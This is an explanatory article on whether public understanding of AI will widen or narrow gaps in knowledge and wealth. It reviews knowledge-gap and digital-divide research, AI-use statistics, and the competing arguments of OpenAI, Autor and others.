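# Public understanding of AI and the gap in knowledge and wealth

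## What it means to understand AI, and how that could affect wealth

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought required a mind, such as writing an essay, recognising a face or finding the fault in a computer program. Public understanding of AI is what people outside the field know about what it is, how it works, what current systems can do and how to use them. The subject became more important in practice after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers in ordinary language. ChatGPT is an example of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request.

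In surveys, nearly everyone has heard of AI, but few people can say how it works, and people with more money and schooling tend to know more about it and use it more. People disagree about whether this difference in knowledge will lead to a difference in wealth, partly because they use the terms loosely. Someone can have some of the abilities called "understanding AI" without the others, and the same is true of the gains called "getting richer".

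### Four kinds of understanding

Having heard of AI is the most common and least demanding kind of understanding. But a good deal of AI is built into products that people use without noticing it, such as Netflix's film recommendations. Sai Wang and colleagues at Hong Kong Baptist University analysed answers from 10,087 American adults, in work that the publisher Taylor & Francis summarised in *Rich more likely to use AI study finds*. They found that feeling informed about AI was a better predictor of whether people recognised it in everyday settings than using it was.

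Knowing how AI works means having a rough but correct picture of it, which for most purposes doesn't require the mathematics. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text which words are likely to come next. Someone who knows this has a reason to expect a chatbot to sometimes produce fluent but false statements.

Knowing what current AI systems can do is different from knowing how they work, and it goes out of date quickly. Someone who gave up on chatbots in 2023 after seeing one botch a long calculation formed a belief that was accurate then but may now be outdated. An engineer can understand language models in detail and still be a year behind on what the products can do.

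Using AI well takes skill in picking suitable tasks, supplying the right information, checking the results, and noticing when it would be quicker to do the job oneself. This skill has become harder to define since AI systems began to work as agents, which carry out a series of steps such as editing files or running other software. Users now decide how much access to give an agent, and some take its report that it ran the checks as proof that it did. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of how to measure competent use and found no validated test that covers the full range of decisions involved in supervising an agent.

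AI literacy is the usual term for the ability to understand, use and judge AI systems, but a single score for all three can mislead. Someone may know a great deal about AI and still trust it when they shouldn't, as Verí points out, while someone else may check every claim carefully with little idea of how the system works. Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, proposes that the important inequality is now in checking answers, since almost anyone can get an answer from a chatbot but fewer people can judge it. Morisco also conjectures, without data, that better educated people will check more.

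### Why test scores and self-ratings disagree

Researchers measure AI literacy either by setting questions with right answers (tested knowledge) or by asking people how much they know (self-reported knowledge). Most early questionnaires used self-reports because they are cheaper to collect, but the results of the two methods agree very little.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan both a test and a self-rating questionnaire. One test question asked which classroom task best suited a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's answers more varied. The answer was brainstorming new character costumes for a video game. The self-ratings used statements such as "I am skilled in using AI applications to help me complete daily tasks." Correlations between the two sets of scores ran from 0.07 to 0.24, where 0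 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Short questionnaires are noisy, which lowers correlations, but a standard correction for this would raise even the highest figure only to about a third. Forty-three participants rated themselves highly but scored poorly, while 59 rated themselves low but had roughly average scores.

Verí pooled three other studies that had collected both test scores and self-ratings from the same people, and found a correlation of 0.055 between them, with a margin of error that includes zero. All three studies came from one research programme and used the same family of self-rating questionnaires, so the figure could well change with other instruments. Poor tests seem an unlikely explanation for the weak correlation, though, because in one of the studies, test scores correlated at 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge and at 0.04 with self-ratings.

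People misjudge their own understanding of AI so badly partly because they rate themselves against different standards. A programmer compares herself with other programmers, while a retired teacher compares himself with his neighbours. Exposure to AI also raises confidence faster than knowledge. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus and colleagues, 2025) uses an older phrase, the "feeling of knowing", for what self-ratings capture. Social media may increase that feeling. *Connecting Social Media Use With Education- and Race-Based Gaps* (Yang, Brossard and colleagues, 2025) found that less educated Americans who used social media more were less likely than better educated ones to gain factual knowledge of contentious science issues, and more likely to gain the impression of knowledge. People who lack knowledge also lack the means to spot their own errors, which psychologists call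 the Dunning-Kruger effect.

Tests have faults too. Zhang and colleagues object that some questions in an existing test depend on technical terms such as "tokenization" (splitting text into pieces that a model can process), so a teacher who uses AI sensibly might get them wrong. Self-reports can also be informative when they concern specific habits, and asking people whether they check AI answers seems to work better than asking whether they are good at using AI. In one set of studies that Verí reviews, people who reported verifying AI answers judged the truth of claims more accurately in a fact-checking task.

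### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. It holds that as the mass media carry more information into a society, people of higher social status acquire it faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to widen rather than narrow. They used education as their measure of status. Under the hypothesis, everybody may learn something, but the better educated learn more. It covers public affairs and science news of general interest, but not subjects with a keen audience of their own, such as sport, lawn care and stock market prices.

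"Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge" (1970) gave five reasons to expect a knowledge gap between people with more and less schooling. People with more schooling read and comprehend better. They already know more, which makes a new story easier to notice and follow. They tend to have wider social circles in which to discuss the news. People also choose, accept and remember information selectively, and schooling affects what they choose. Finally, newspapers carried most of the science news at the time, wrote it for higher-status readers, and dropped a topic once it stopped being new. Most of these reasons apply readily to AI. For example, a consultant whose colleagues share AI tips over lunch has the prior knowledge and social contacts before she reads any articles on the subject.

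Between 1949 and 1965 American pollsters repeatedly asked people whether they thought man would reach the moon. The share who did rose from under 20 per cent to over 80 per cent among the college educated, and reached 38 per cent among people with only a grade-school education. A newspaper strike provided a rough test of whether the knowledge gap shrinks when people get less news. After a week without papers, college-educated residents of the affected town scored 0.44 points higher than high-school-educated ones on an 11-question current affairs quiz, while in a nearby town with its paper still running the difference was 1.08 points. Both results are open to doubt, because believing in a moon landing is a loose measure of knowledge, the make-up of each educational group changed over the 16 years, and nobody had quizzed the two towns before the strike. A field experiment with 600 people in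 Minneapolis and St Paul found weak evidence of the same pattern. Education predicted understanding of a science article somewhat better when newspapers had already covered the topic heavily.

Knowledge gaps sometimes close. Tichenor and colleagues had little doubt that the July 1969 moon landing convinced practically everyone, whatever their schooling, that people could reach the moon. They attributed this to saturation, which happens when coverage is so intense and prolonged that the well informed have little left to learn and the rest catch up. They thought this was rare because editors usually move on when only the most active readers have absorbed the story. They also wondered whether television might narrow gaps, since its audience depended less on education.

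Half a century of later research has mostly supported them. *What we do and don't know* (Lind and Boomgaarden, 2019) combined studies from 1966 to 2018 and found support for the central claim. Television left gaps unchanged, while print and online media appeared to widen them. The review found the link between education and knowledge only on topics that were not politically contested, so the link may not hold for AI as the subject becomes partisan. Boukes and Vliegenthart (2019), in *The Knowledge Gap Across Modality*, note remaining doubts about whether the pattern holds for every form of news. *Bridging the Knowledge Gap in Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that seeing AI content on social media was associated with greater knowledge of AI, but that the gap between social groups changed little.

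At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Wirz, de León and colleagues tracked what 874 people in Switzerland and Germany read online and compared it with what they knew (*Tracing Knowledge Gaps*, 2025). Less educated people read less news about the virus, but they learned more than better educated people did from the articles they read. If AI is similar, the main obstacle to closing the gap is that some people never come across the information, which is an easier problem than an inability to absorb it.

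### Three levels of the digital divide

The knowledge gap hypothesis is about information. Related research on technology centres on the digital divide, which means inequality in access to digital technology, in skill and use, and in the benefits people gain from using it.

Access came first because it was the obvious problem in the 1990s, when some households had an internet connection and others had none. By 2001 so many Americans were online that Eszter Hargittai, in *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2001), thought the split between users and non-users had become much less useful. She recorded how a random sample of internet users in New Jersey looked things up. The first 63 people varied enormously in how long they took to find the same kind of information. Differences in skill and in what people do online became the second level of the divide. The third level is about results. van Deursen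 and Helsper (2015), in *The third-level digital divide*, surveyed a representative sample of the Dutch population and concluded that people of higher status got more out of the internet in several important areas of life. How much they used it did not explain the difference.

Access is the easiest level to measure for AI, and the evidence there is somewhat encouraging. Internet researchers had long argued over whether gaps fade as a technology spreads ("normalization") or persist ("stratification"). Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, found that the gap was smaller for AI in most of the 16 European countries where the comparison was possible. But the share of people who used a tool in the last three months mostly measures access, and only a little of the second level, how people use the tools. A student who asked for a joke counts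 the same as an analyst who automated half her week's work.

How people use AI could affect their wealth. Early internet studies found that advantaged users spent more of their time on email and news, while others spent more on entertainment. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) suggests that using AI for work and study rather than leisure could lead to different economic outcomes. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian adults, found that purposeful, productive use was concentrated among people with training and stronger skills, and that training was unevenly spread across social groups. Differences in training can therefore lead to differences in how people use AI, which could in turn contribute to differences in wealth.

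### Income, wealth and the division of the proceeds

Income is what a household receives over a period, usually a year, such as wages, pensions, interest, rent and dividends. Wealth is the value of what it owns minus what it owes. A couple who earn $70,000 a year and have a $300,000 house, a $250,000 mortgage and $10,000 in the bank have $60,000 in wealth.

AI could affect pay and wealth differently. Suppose that skill with AI raises the pay of a couple earning $70,000 by a tenth, and that they save half of the extra. Ignoring tax and interest, they are $35,000 wealthier after ten years. If enthusiasm for AI raises share prices by a fifth, a household with $500,000 in shares gains $100,000, perhaps without ever having used a chatbot. So evidence that AI narrows differences in pay would not show that it narrows differences in wealth.

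To describe who gains from a new technology, economists also use the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay. The rest, capital income, goes to the owners of companies, land, buildings and machines. If a country's income rises from 100 to 110 while the labour share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, workers' pay, which most people live on, rises only from 60 to 60.5. Owners' income rises by nearly a quarter, from 40 to 49.5.

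Skill-biased technological change raises the pay of skilled workers relative to other workers. Spreadsheets, for example, make an hour of an accountant's work more valuable and leave clerks with less arithmetic to do. Whether AI has this effect is an open question, and even if it does, that would not settle how income is split between workers and owners.

### How knowledge could become advantage

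Informed elites, people with unusual knowledge of AI and the means to act on it, stand to gain more than the averages suggest. They are skilled professional users, people who build or fund AI, and people who advise on policy. Their means matter as much as their knowledge, and the two are hard to separate. An investor who did well out of AI, for example, may have had good judgement or simply a lot of money at the right moment.

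The most familiar way that understanding AI can increase wealth is by raising earnings. A worker who knows what AI can do and uses it well does more or better work, and then gets a raise, a better job or more clients. Smaller pieces of knowledge can also help. Wang gives the example of job applicants who know that employers screen applications with AI and write their résumés accordingly, while others miss out without learning why. These gains depend on the knowledge staying scarce, because employers pay little extra for what everyone can do, and on employers not keeping all of the gain.

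Understanding AI can also lead people to own assets that rise in value. Someone who sees early what AI can do may start a company, take a job that pays partly in shares, or invest in firms likely to profit. Ordinary savers have less opportunity to gain this way, because investing takes spare money and the price of a promising share usually already reflects its prospects. People can also gain without understanding AI, for example if their pension fund holds technology shares that rise in value.

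Influence over rules is the least visible way that understanding AI could affect wealth. Governments decide how to tax AI companies, who is liable when a system does harm, whether developers may train on other people's work, and which firms may merge. People who can follow these debates are better placed to shape the rules, which then bind everyone else. The academic case for this rests on broader research on political knowledge. *Comparing the Effects of New Media and Old Media Use* (2011), which draws on American election surveys from 2008 and 2009, treats such knowledge as a resource tied to power and inclusion. A few well-placed advisers could have more influence over the rules than millions of competent AI users.

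People weigh these routes differently and fall into three camps. One holds that those who understand AI will become wealthier than others, because they learn sooner, use the tools better and so earn more. Another holds that AI will narrow the gap, because it gives less skilled people abilities that used to take years of training. The third holds that ownership matters more than understanding, because the largest gains will go to whoever owns the models, chips and companies, however well everyone else learns to use AI.

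## The view that people who understand AI will pull ahead

Those who expect people who understand AI to pull ahead argue in four steps. Getting value from AI takes skill, and skill grows with use. Early users were already better educated and better paid than average. They then use their gains to get better tools and more practice, so their lead keeps growing. The conclusion depends heavily on the last step, because without it others can catch up.

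### Getting value from AI takes skill

The best-known statement of this point is OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang*, which it addressed to governments in January 2026. OpenAI defines the capability overhang as the gap between what AI tools can do and what typical users do with them. To estimate this gap, OpenAI counted tokens, the pieces of words that a language model reads and writes. Recent models can work through a question before answering it, and they produce more "reasoning tokens" when the question takes more work. OpenAI calls a person's total the amount of "thinking capabilities" they use.

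OpenAI compared users on the same plan, ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month. Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as much thinking as the median user. They used almost three times as much per message, so the gap comes from both harder questions and more of them. OpenAI's own staff averaged 15 times the median. Among active users at companies that pay for ChatGPT, 19 per cent had never tried its data analysis tool.

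In a comparison of more than 70 countries, ChatGPT Plus users in the leading countries used three times as much thinking as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. OpenAI notes that the $20 price is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so the people who pay it there are probably unusually keen. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whole populations. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) still warns that some countries could fall behind "in ways that will be difficult to reverse". Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs OpenAI's programme for governments.

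The sevenfold figure is a weak measure of the overhang because, as OpenAI concedes, it compares users with one another and not with what the models can do. Heavy users are far above the median in most activities. Tokens also measure how much work the model did, which depends on what people need. A tax lawyer will use more tokens than a retired gardener, even if both get everything they want from the chatbot.

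Andrej Karpathy, who formerly worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, described a gap in what people believe AI can do. In an April 2026 post quoted in Axios' *The three realities of AI*, he wrote that many people still judged AI by the free version of ChatGPT they had tried, while people who paid for the best agents and used them for programming or research watched them finish work that would once have taken days. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other. He said AI had improved most in technical work because businesses pay more for it and because a program either passes its tests or fails them, which makes it easy to reward a model for success during training. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, added that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many people would expect.

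In his post, Karpathy discusses perceptions of AI and makes no claim about wealth. But someone who thinks AI can't do a job won't try using it for that job, so an outdated belief can cost money. An outdated belief is also easier to correct than a lack of skill, since a colleague could correct it in an afternoon with a good demonstration.

Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested whether skill matters among people with the same tool. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56 per cent on the final test, against 48 per cent for the others. Students who were good at prompting ChatGPT and checking its answers gained more from it, while the least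 skilled gained little or even did worse. Students with better grades or more prior knowledge did not gain more. Two problems weaken the result. More students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20 against 9), and the paper is inconsistent about whether students rated their own AI skill or the researchers inferred it from behaviour.

Skill also matters more in some tasks than in others. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI in a university course, reviews earlier experiments and concludes that AI narrowed differences when it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or when its output was reliable. The cases in which AI widened differences or did harm were those where users had to decide for themselves what to accept.

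### Does skill grow with use?

Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, found that people who had used Claude for six months or more had a 10 per cent higher success rate, though they may have been more capable to begin with. *America's next class war*, a March 2026 Axios column, took this as a sign of a new class divide. It argued that the real split is between experienced users and newcomers, described "a skills gap hardening into a class gap in real time", and saw early signs of a two-tier workforce.

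Axios mentioned that the early users might simply have been more sophisticated, but it gave no figures on pay. It also told readers they could cross the divide by experimenting until they became fluent. If so, this divide is much easier to cross than most class divides, which six months of practice usually can't overcome.

Practice alone may not be enough, either. Anand and Idan had some beginners in the ChatGPT group study for four hours a day instead of three, and they scored no better (37 per cent against 38). Other beginners got a short roadmap of topics to cover and averaged 45 per cent. Their scores were also closer together, and the least skilled students apparently gained most. The roadmap seems to have helped more than the extra hours, though the differences were only marginally significant and three days is a short time to develop a skill.

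### Who started first

Surveys broadly support the claim that richer and better educated people took up AI sooner, and the pattern is similar for companies. *From assistance to execution* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that American public companies that had bought OpenAI's business product had more assets, employed more people and spent more on research than those that hadn't.

Inside companies the pattern can reverse. Six months after a company adopted ChatGPT, its early-career employees were sending 13 more messages a week than its executives. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), a survey of 109 developers, found that the heaviest users tended to have less formal education. One explanation it offers is that heavy use teaches people to use AI better, and another is that these developers had more to catch up on. These findings suggest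 that AI skill need not follow rank, but they don't remove the head start, since a junior analyst at a large company is still better off than most people.

### What the gains pay for

The best AI tools cost more. When *Artificial Intelligence for the few* compared prices with incomes, ChatGPT's most expensive individual plan was $200 a month. The paper applied a United Nations rule that broadband is affordable if it costs no more than 2 per cent of income. By that rule, a $20 plan requires an income of $12,000 a year and the $200 plan requires $120,000, an income only the top fifth of American earners have. The rule is strict for something that might raise a person's earnings. Anyone who could reliably earn an extra $300 a month with the $200 plan would gain by buying it, whatever their income, if they could pay the first $200.

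Illingworth (2026), in *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It*, cites bank card data suggesting that about 2 per cent of American households pay for an AI subscription, mostly at $20. Employers probably pay for many of the people who use expensive tools, so getting a job at the right company may matter more than having spare money. Better-paid work also uses more computing. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical work conversation about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one from the lowest-paid third.

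Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's $2 trillion sovereign wealth fund, worries about the same process between countries. He told the Financial Times, as EnterpriseAM reported, that he saw "a real potential for splitting the world" into countries that can afford AI and those that can't. He said a country needs education, electricity and digital infrastructure before it can benefit. He has been blunter about companies, telling a Norwegian audience that those not involved now will "never get back on the offensive", according to Top1000funds' *Attacking on all sides*. But he doesn't treat the outcome as settled, and later told RTÉ that society should use AI to "lift everybody up".

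AI agents could make money matter more. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) argues that people will differ in whether they can get an agent at all, how good it is and how many they can run. The number matters because running fifty agents is closer to having a staff than to having a better spreadsheet. Agents may also compete directly, so a tenant whose free agent negotiates the rent with a landlord's expensive one could lose out even though both have AI.

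Sharp and colleagues present this as a risk, not a forecast. Cheap, capable agents could fill in forms and bargain for people who can't afford a lawyer. Running more copies of the same agent brings diminishing returns, and technical skill may matter less as people learn to delegate in ordinary language. But they doubt that earlier findings that AI helped less experienced workers most will apply to agents that run whole processes with little human input. VentureBeat points out that those findings may also hold only for people who use AI regularly, and many workers don't.

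### Compounding or catching up

Suppose two workers each produce 100 units a year. One keeps finding better ways to use AI, and her output grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other's grows by 2 per cent. After ten years they produce 163 and 122 units, a gap of 34 per cent. After twenty years the gap is 79 per cent, and it keeps widening as long as her output grows faster.

Suppose instead that AI can raise a worker's output from 100 to at most 130, and that each year of use closes half of the remaining distance. A worker who starts immediately produces 126 after three years. If a second worker starts then, at 100, the gap is 26 per cent. It falls to 11 per cent a year later and to 3 per cent two years after that, and by the tenth year it has almost vanished.

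People who predict a lasting divide expect the first pattern. The second pattern would still leave a difference in wealth, because the early starter has produced about 90 more units over the ten years, nearly a year of her original output. If her pay rose with her output, she could have saved some of the extra. But apart from the return on those savings, her advantage stops growing.

The gap widens in both patterns until the latecomer starts, so they are hard to tell apart from a few years of data. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* (2026), the tenth of its business customers that used AI most generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as typical firms in June, up from 2.6 times in January. This may not be compounding, because OpenAI ranks the firms afresh every month and the leaders in June may not be the leaders from January. Agents also generate far more text than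 chatbots, so a firm that switches to them can move up the ranking within weeks.

If each new model lets skilled users do more, there may always be more to learn, which favours people who keep up. But each new model also makes some old skills worthless, so a newcomer has less to learn than the early users did.

### Selling AI and wasting it

Many of the people making this argument profit from it. OpenAI sells AI, and its report on the overhang recommends its own programme to governments as the remedy. The analyst Benedict Evans, in *How will OpenAI compete?*, suspects that talk of a gap between what models can do and how people use them is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't suit most people yet. He notes that 80 per cent of ChatGPT users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that only 5 per cent of users pay. Tangen has a stake too. In *Norges Bank's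 management of the Government Pension Fund Global* (2026), he told the Norwegian parliament that the fund had earned 1,614 billion kroner in five years from the seven largest American technology companies.

A claim made by someone with a commercial interest needs checking, but it may still be true. Anand and Idan, who work at universities, also found that people got very different results from the same free tool. But they gave all their students the same task, so their experiment can't test Evans's objection, which is about people whose daily lives give them little reason to use a chatbot.

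Using AI heavily also doesn't necessarily bring benefits. In spring 2026 some technology companies encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, said that something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. By July many employers' AI bills had risen without a similar gain in productivity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026).

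Jellyfish's *Is “tokenmaxxing” cost effective?* (2026) compares AI use and output among 12,000 software developers at 200 companies. In the first quarter of 2026, the fifth who spent least used about $3 worth of tokens each and completed 11 code changes on average, while the fifth who spent most used $1,822 worth and completed 23. That is roughly $150 for each extra change, which may be cheap compared with a developer's salary. But some of the difference probably reflects busy developers using more AI, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value.

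Jellyfish also found that the heaviest users used nearly ten times as many tokens per change as the median developer and produced about twice as much. If ChatGPT users are like these developers, OpenAI's sevenfold gap in thinking corresponds to a much smaller gap in work done.

Workers who save time by using AI may not earn more for it. Fortune (2026) reported a Boston Consulting Group survey of nearly 12,000 employees, in which 42 per cent said that regular AI use saved them about a working day a week. But 66 per cent had received little or no guidance on what to do with the time they saved.

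Defenders of the view can reply that people waste tokens because they lack skill. Someone who sends every email through the most expensive model doesn't understand AI well, however many tokens they use. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business value, since a short answer can be worth more than a long one. The reply is fair, but it weakens the evidence from OpenAI's figures, because a high token count could mean that someone is pulling ahead or only that they are wasting money.

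## The view that AI will narrow the gap

Other economists think AI could be most helpful to people who have had the least chance to become experts. The best known is David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He asks why some skills pay well and others don't, and says little about who uses AI most.

### Expert work for more people

Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that expertise earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the median American controller earned $132,250 and the median guard $33,380. Most controllers could start work as crossing guards immediately, while a guard would need years of training to become a controller.

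New technology changes which expertise is scarce. In Autor's history, factories ruined many artisans but eventually created jobs for people who could read, count and follow exact procedures, such as machinists and bookkeepers. Computers then did much of that rule-following work more cheaply. They also gave professionals quicker access to information, which made their decisions more valuable. Graduates' pay rose steeply, while people who might once have become clerks competed for low-paid service jobs. Computers couldn't make the professionals' decisions, because nobody can write down all the rules for a difficult medical case.

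AI learns from examples, so it can pick up some skills that no one has written down. Autor calls it an "inversion technology" because it could reverse the effects of earlier computers. With AI's advice, a nurse or a paralegal might do some of the work that only doctors and lawyers do now. Workers without degrees would then earn more, and health care, education and legal advice would cost less.

Autor's example of shared expertise is the nurse practitioner, an American nurse with an extra master's degree who can diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. The number of nurse practitioners nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median salary reached $125,900. Electronic records helped, but the profession also needed new courses, a certification system and a long fight with the doctors' lobby over what nurses could legally do. Nurse practitioners had years of training before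 they started.

Autor doesn't think AI can replace that training, and he warns that AI is hazardous for people who lack the basics of a job. He calls his thesis "not a forecast but a claim about what is attainable".

### Prediction and judgement

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) think AI could either reverse inequality or make it worse. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, they divide a decision into prediction (how likely each outcome is) and judgement (how good or bad each outcome would be).

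Suppose an AI system tells two surgeons that a lump has a 10 per cent chance of being cancer. One thinks that missing a cancer is 20 times as bad as operating needlessly. She should operate, because 0.1 × 20 is more than 0.9 × 1. The other thinks it is 5 times as bad and should wait, because 0.1 × 5 is less than 0.9 × 1. The surgeons now predict equally well, so any difference in the quality of their decisions comes from judgement.

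AI should narrow the gap between workers who differ mainly in how well they predict. An experienced call-centre agent knows which reply is likely to solve a customer's problem, and AI can give a new agent the same prediction. But AI should widen the gap if workers differ mainly in judgement, because the better ones will recognise its good suggestions while the others waste effort on bad ones. Agrawal and colleagues expect similar effects between countries. Call-centre wages might rise in India relative to the United States, while more research might move to the United States, which attracts many of the best students and scientists.

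The evidence that AI widens gaps in judgement is thin. The article originally relied on a study of scientists by an MIT student, but MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the study's data. The article now cites Roldán-Monés's *When GenAI increases inequality* (2024), an experiment in which randomly chosen students in a university debating competition got help from AI. Stronger debaters became 12 per cent more likely to win, and weaker ones gained little. The average effect was not significant, according to *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*, published by Esade, the business school where Roldán-Monés works. The experiment sorted students by academic ability, which isn't the same as judgement.

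The evidence that AI narrows the gap is stronger. Several experiments have found that weaker workers gain most from AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces et al., 2026) found that AI closed three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated adults on a business task.

### Plain language and borrowed experience

Until recently, people who wanted a computer to do something new had to program it or learn to use someone else's software. A chatbot accepts requests in ordinary language, so a shopkeeper who has never written a spreadsheet formula can ask it which products are losing money.

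The internet inspired similar hopes. In 2005 Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape, said that a 14-year-old in Romania or Bangalore had all the information and tools needed to apply knowledge. Autor thinks the gap widened instead, because information is mainly useful to people who know how to make decisions with it. He expects AI to do better because it can help people make those decisions.

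Even so, people need some knowledge to describe a problem. Autor imagines following a YouTube video to replace the fuse box in his 19th-century house, then finding that his fuse box differs slightly from the one in the video. A chatbot could adapt its advice to a photograph, but he would still have to know what to photograph and when to stop.

AI can also pass experienced workers' methods to novices. Autor reports that new agents at one call centre took three months with an AI assistant to reach the level that usually took ten. But that doesn't show how much they had learned, since they still had the assistant.

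Autor has since tested this with 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which of the lawyers got an AI drafting assistant and followed them all for three months. The assistant improved drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. The 90-day gain would lift an average lawyer above about 65 per cent of colleagues. Lawyers with less than seven years' experience gained most.

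Everyone then reviewed a patent without AI. Among experienced lawyers, those who had used the assistant beat those who hadn't by 0.45 standard deviations. Among junior lawyers, the assistant made no difference on average, though the newsletter The Signal reports that it led to more good results and more poor ones. So the assistant narrowed the gap between experienced and junior lawyers while they were using it, but seems to have widened the gap in what they could do alone. In an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, Autor warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence".

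The result for junior lawyers could easily change in a larger study. Only 24 of them took the test without AI, and 7 of those had worked without the assistant, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Google also paid for the experiment and supplied the tool. If lawyers always have AI at work, their unaided skill may matter mainly for catching its mistakes.

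### Cheaper and easier AI

Many AI companies offer free versions of their products. Some developers also release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Any company with enough computers can sell access to such a model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of running it. This also limits how much other companies can charge for slightly better models.

Free versions can lag behind paid ones, but how much that matters depends on the task. A one-year lag makes almost no difference to someone writing a letter of complaint, because last year's tools could already write a good one. The lag matters more when AI agents compete, as in the earlier tenant and landlord example, because the weaker agent can keep losing even as it improves. Open-weight models don't remove this problem, because the largest ones need expensive computers.

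Better models also make some prompting skills unnecessary. In 2022, people got noticeably better answers to arithmetic problems by adding "let's think step by step" to their requests. Recent models reason step by step without being told, so early users have lost that advantage.

Skill still affects how often people succeed with AI. According to *Who the Agent Rewards*, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, in June 2026. Novices achieved verified success in about 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for intermediate and expert users. The small difference between intermediates and experts suggests that basic competence, which is easier to teach than mastery, brings most of the benefit. But users chose their own tasks, and if experts chose harder ones, the figures understate the value of their skill.

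It may be easier to build AI that people can use without knowing how to phrase a request than AI they can use without knowing when to trust it. Autor describes an experiment in which an AI system's predictions were at least as accurate as those of nearly two-thirds of the participating radiologists, but using it didn't improve their diagnoses. They often overruled its confident predictions and followed its uncertain ones.

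Better models could also undermine Autor's argument, which depends on AI being good enough to help a partly trained worker but not good enough to replace her. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, expect this to hold in many jobs, because a machine must be almost flawless to work alone but only useful to assist. The need for near-flawless work will protect fewer jobs as AI agents become more reliable.

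### Why a gap can widen before it closes

New technologies usually reach richer people first. The share of people who use one tends to follow an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while the product is expensive and unfamiliar, faster as prices fall and people see their friends using it, and slowly again once few non-users remain. A common formula for the curve is

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where t is the year, m is the year in which half the group uses the technology, and r sets how quickly it spreads. Suppose r is 0.5, and half of a richer group uses the technology by year 8 and half of a poorer group by year 13.

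| Year | Richer group | Poorer group | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 2 |
| 5 | 18% | 2% | 16 |
| 10 | 73% | 18% | 55 |
| 15 | 97% | 73% | 24 |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 3 |

The poorer group is always exactly five years behind, but the gap in use grows to 55 percentage points and then almost disappears. Between years 5 and 10, the gap more than triples in percentage points, while the richer group's rate of use falls from ten times the poorer group's to four times. Two people could therefore look at the same figures and disagree about whether the gap was growing.

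Internet use in the United States followed this pattern. In the early 1990s hardly anyone was online, so there was almost no gap. In 2000, Pew Research Center surveys found that 81 per cent of adults with household incomes of $75,000 or more used the internet, against 34 per cent of those with incomes under $30,000. This 47-point gap narrowed to 23 points by 2015 (97 against 74 per cent) and to 13 points by 2021 (99 against 86 per cent).

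Other gaps can remain even as the gap in use closes. In 2021, about four in ten adults in the lower-income group still had no broadband at home. The curve also describes the spread of a single product, while AI keeps changing. If a much better kind of AI appears every few years, poorer people may catch up with each kind only after richer people have moved on to the next.

### What a widely shared skill is worth

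By Autor's own reasoning, a skill loses value when AI makes it common. Acemoglu and colleagues call technologies that let less expert workers do what once took more training "expertise-leveling", and they say these have both winners and losers. Ride-hailing apps, for example, removed the need for drivers to know the streets. The number of American taxi and private-hire drivers rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to those of other workers. Many people got work they couldn't have done before, but established drivers faced far more competition.

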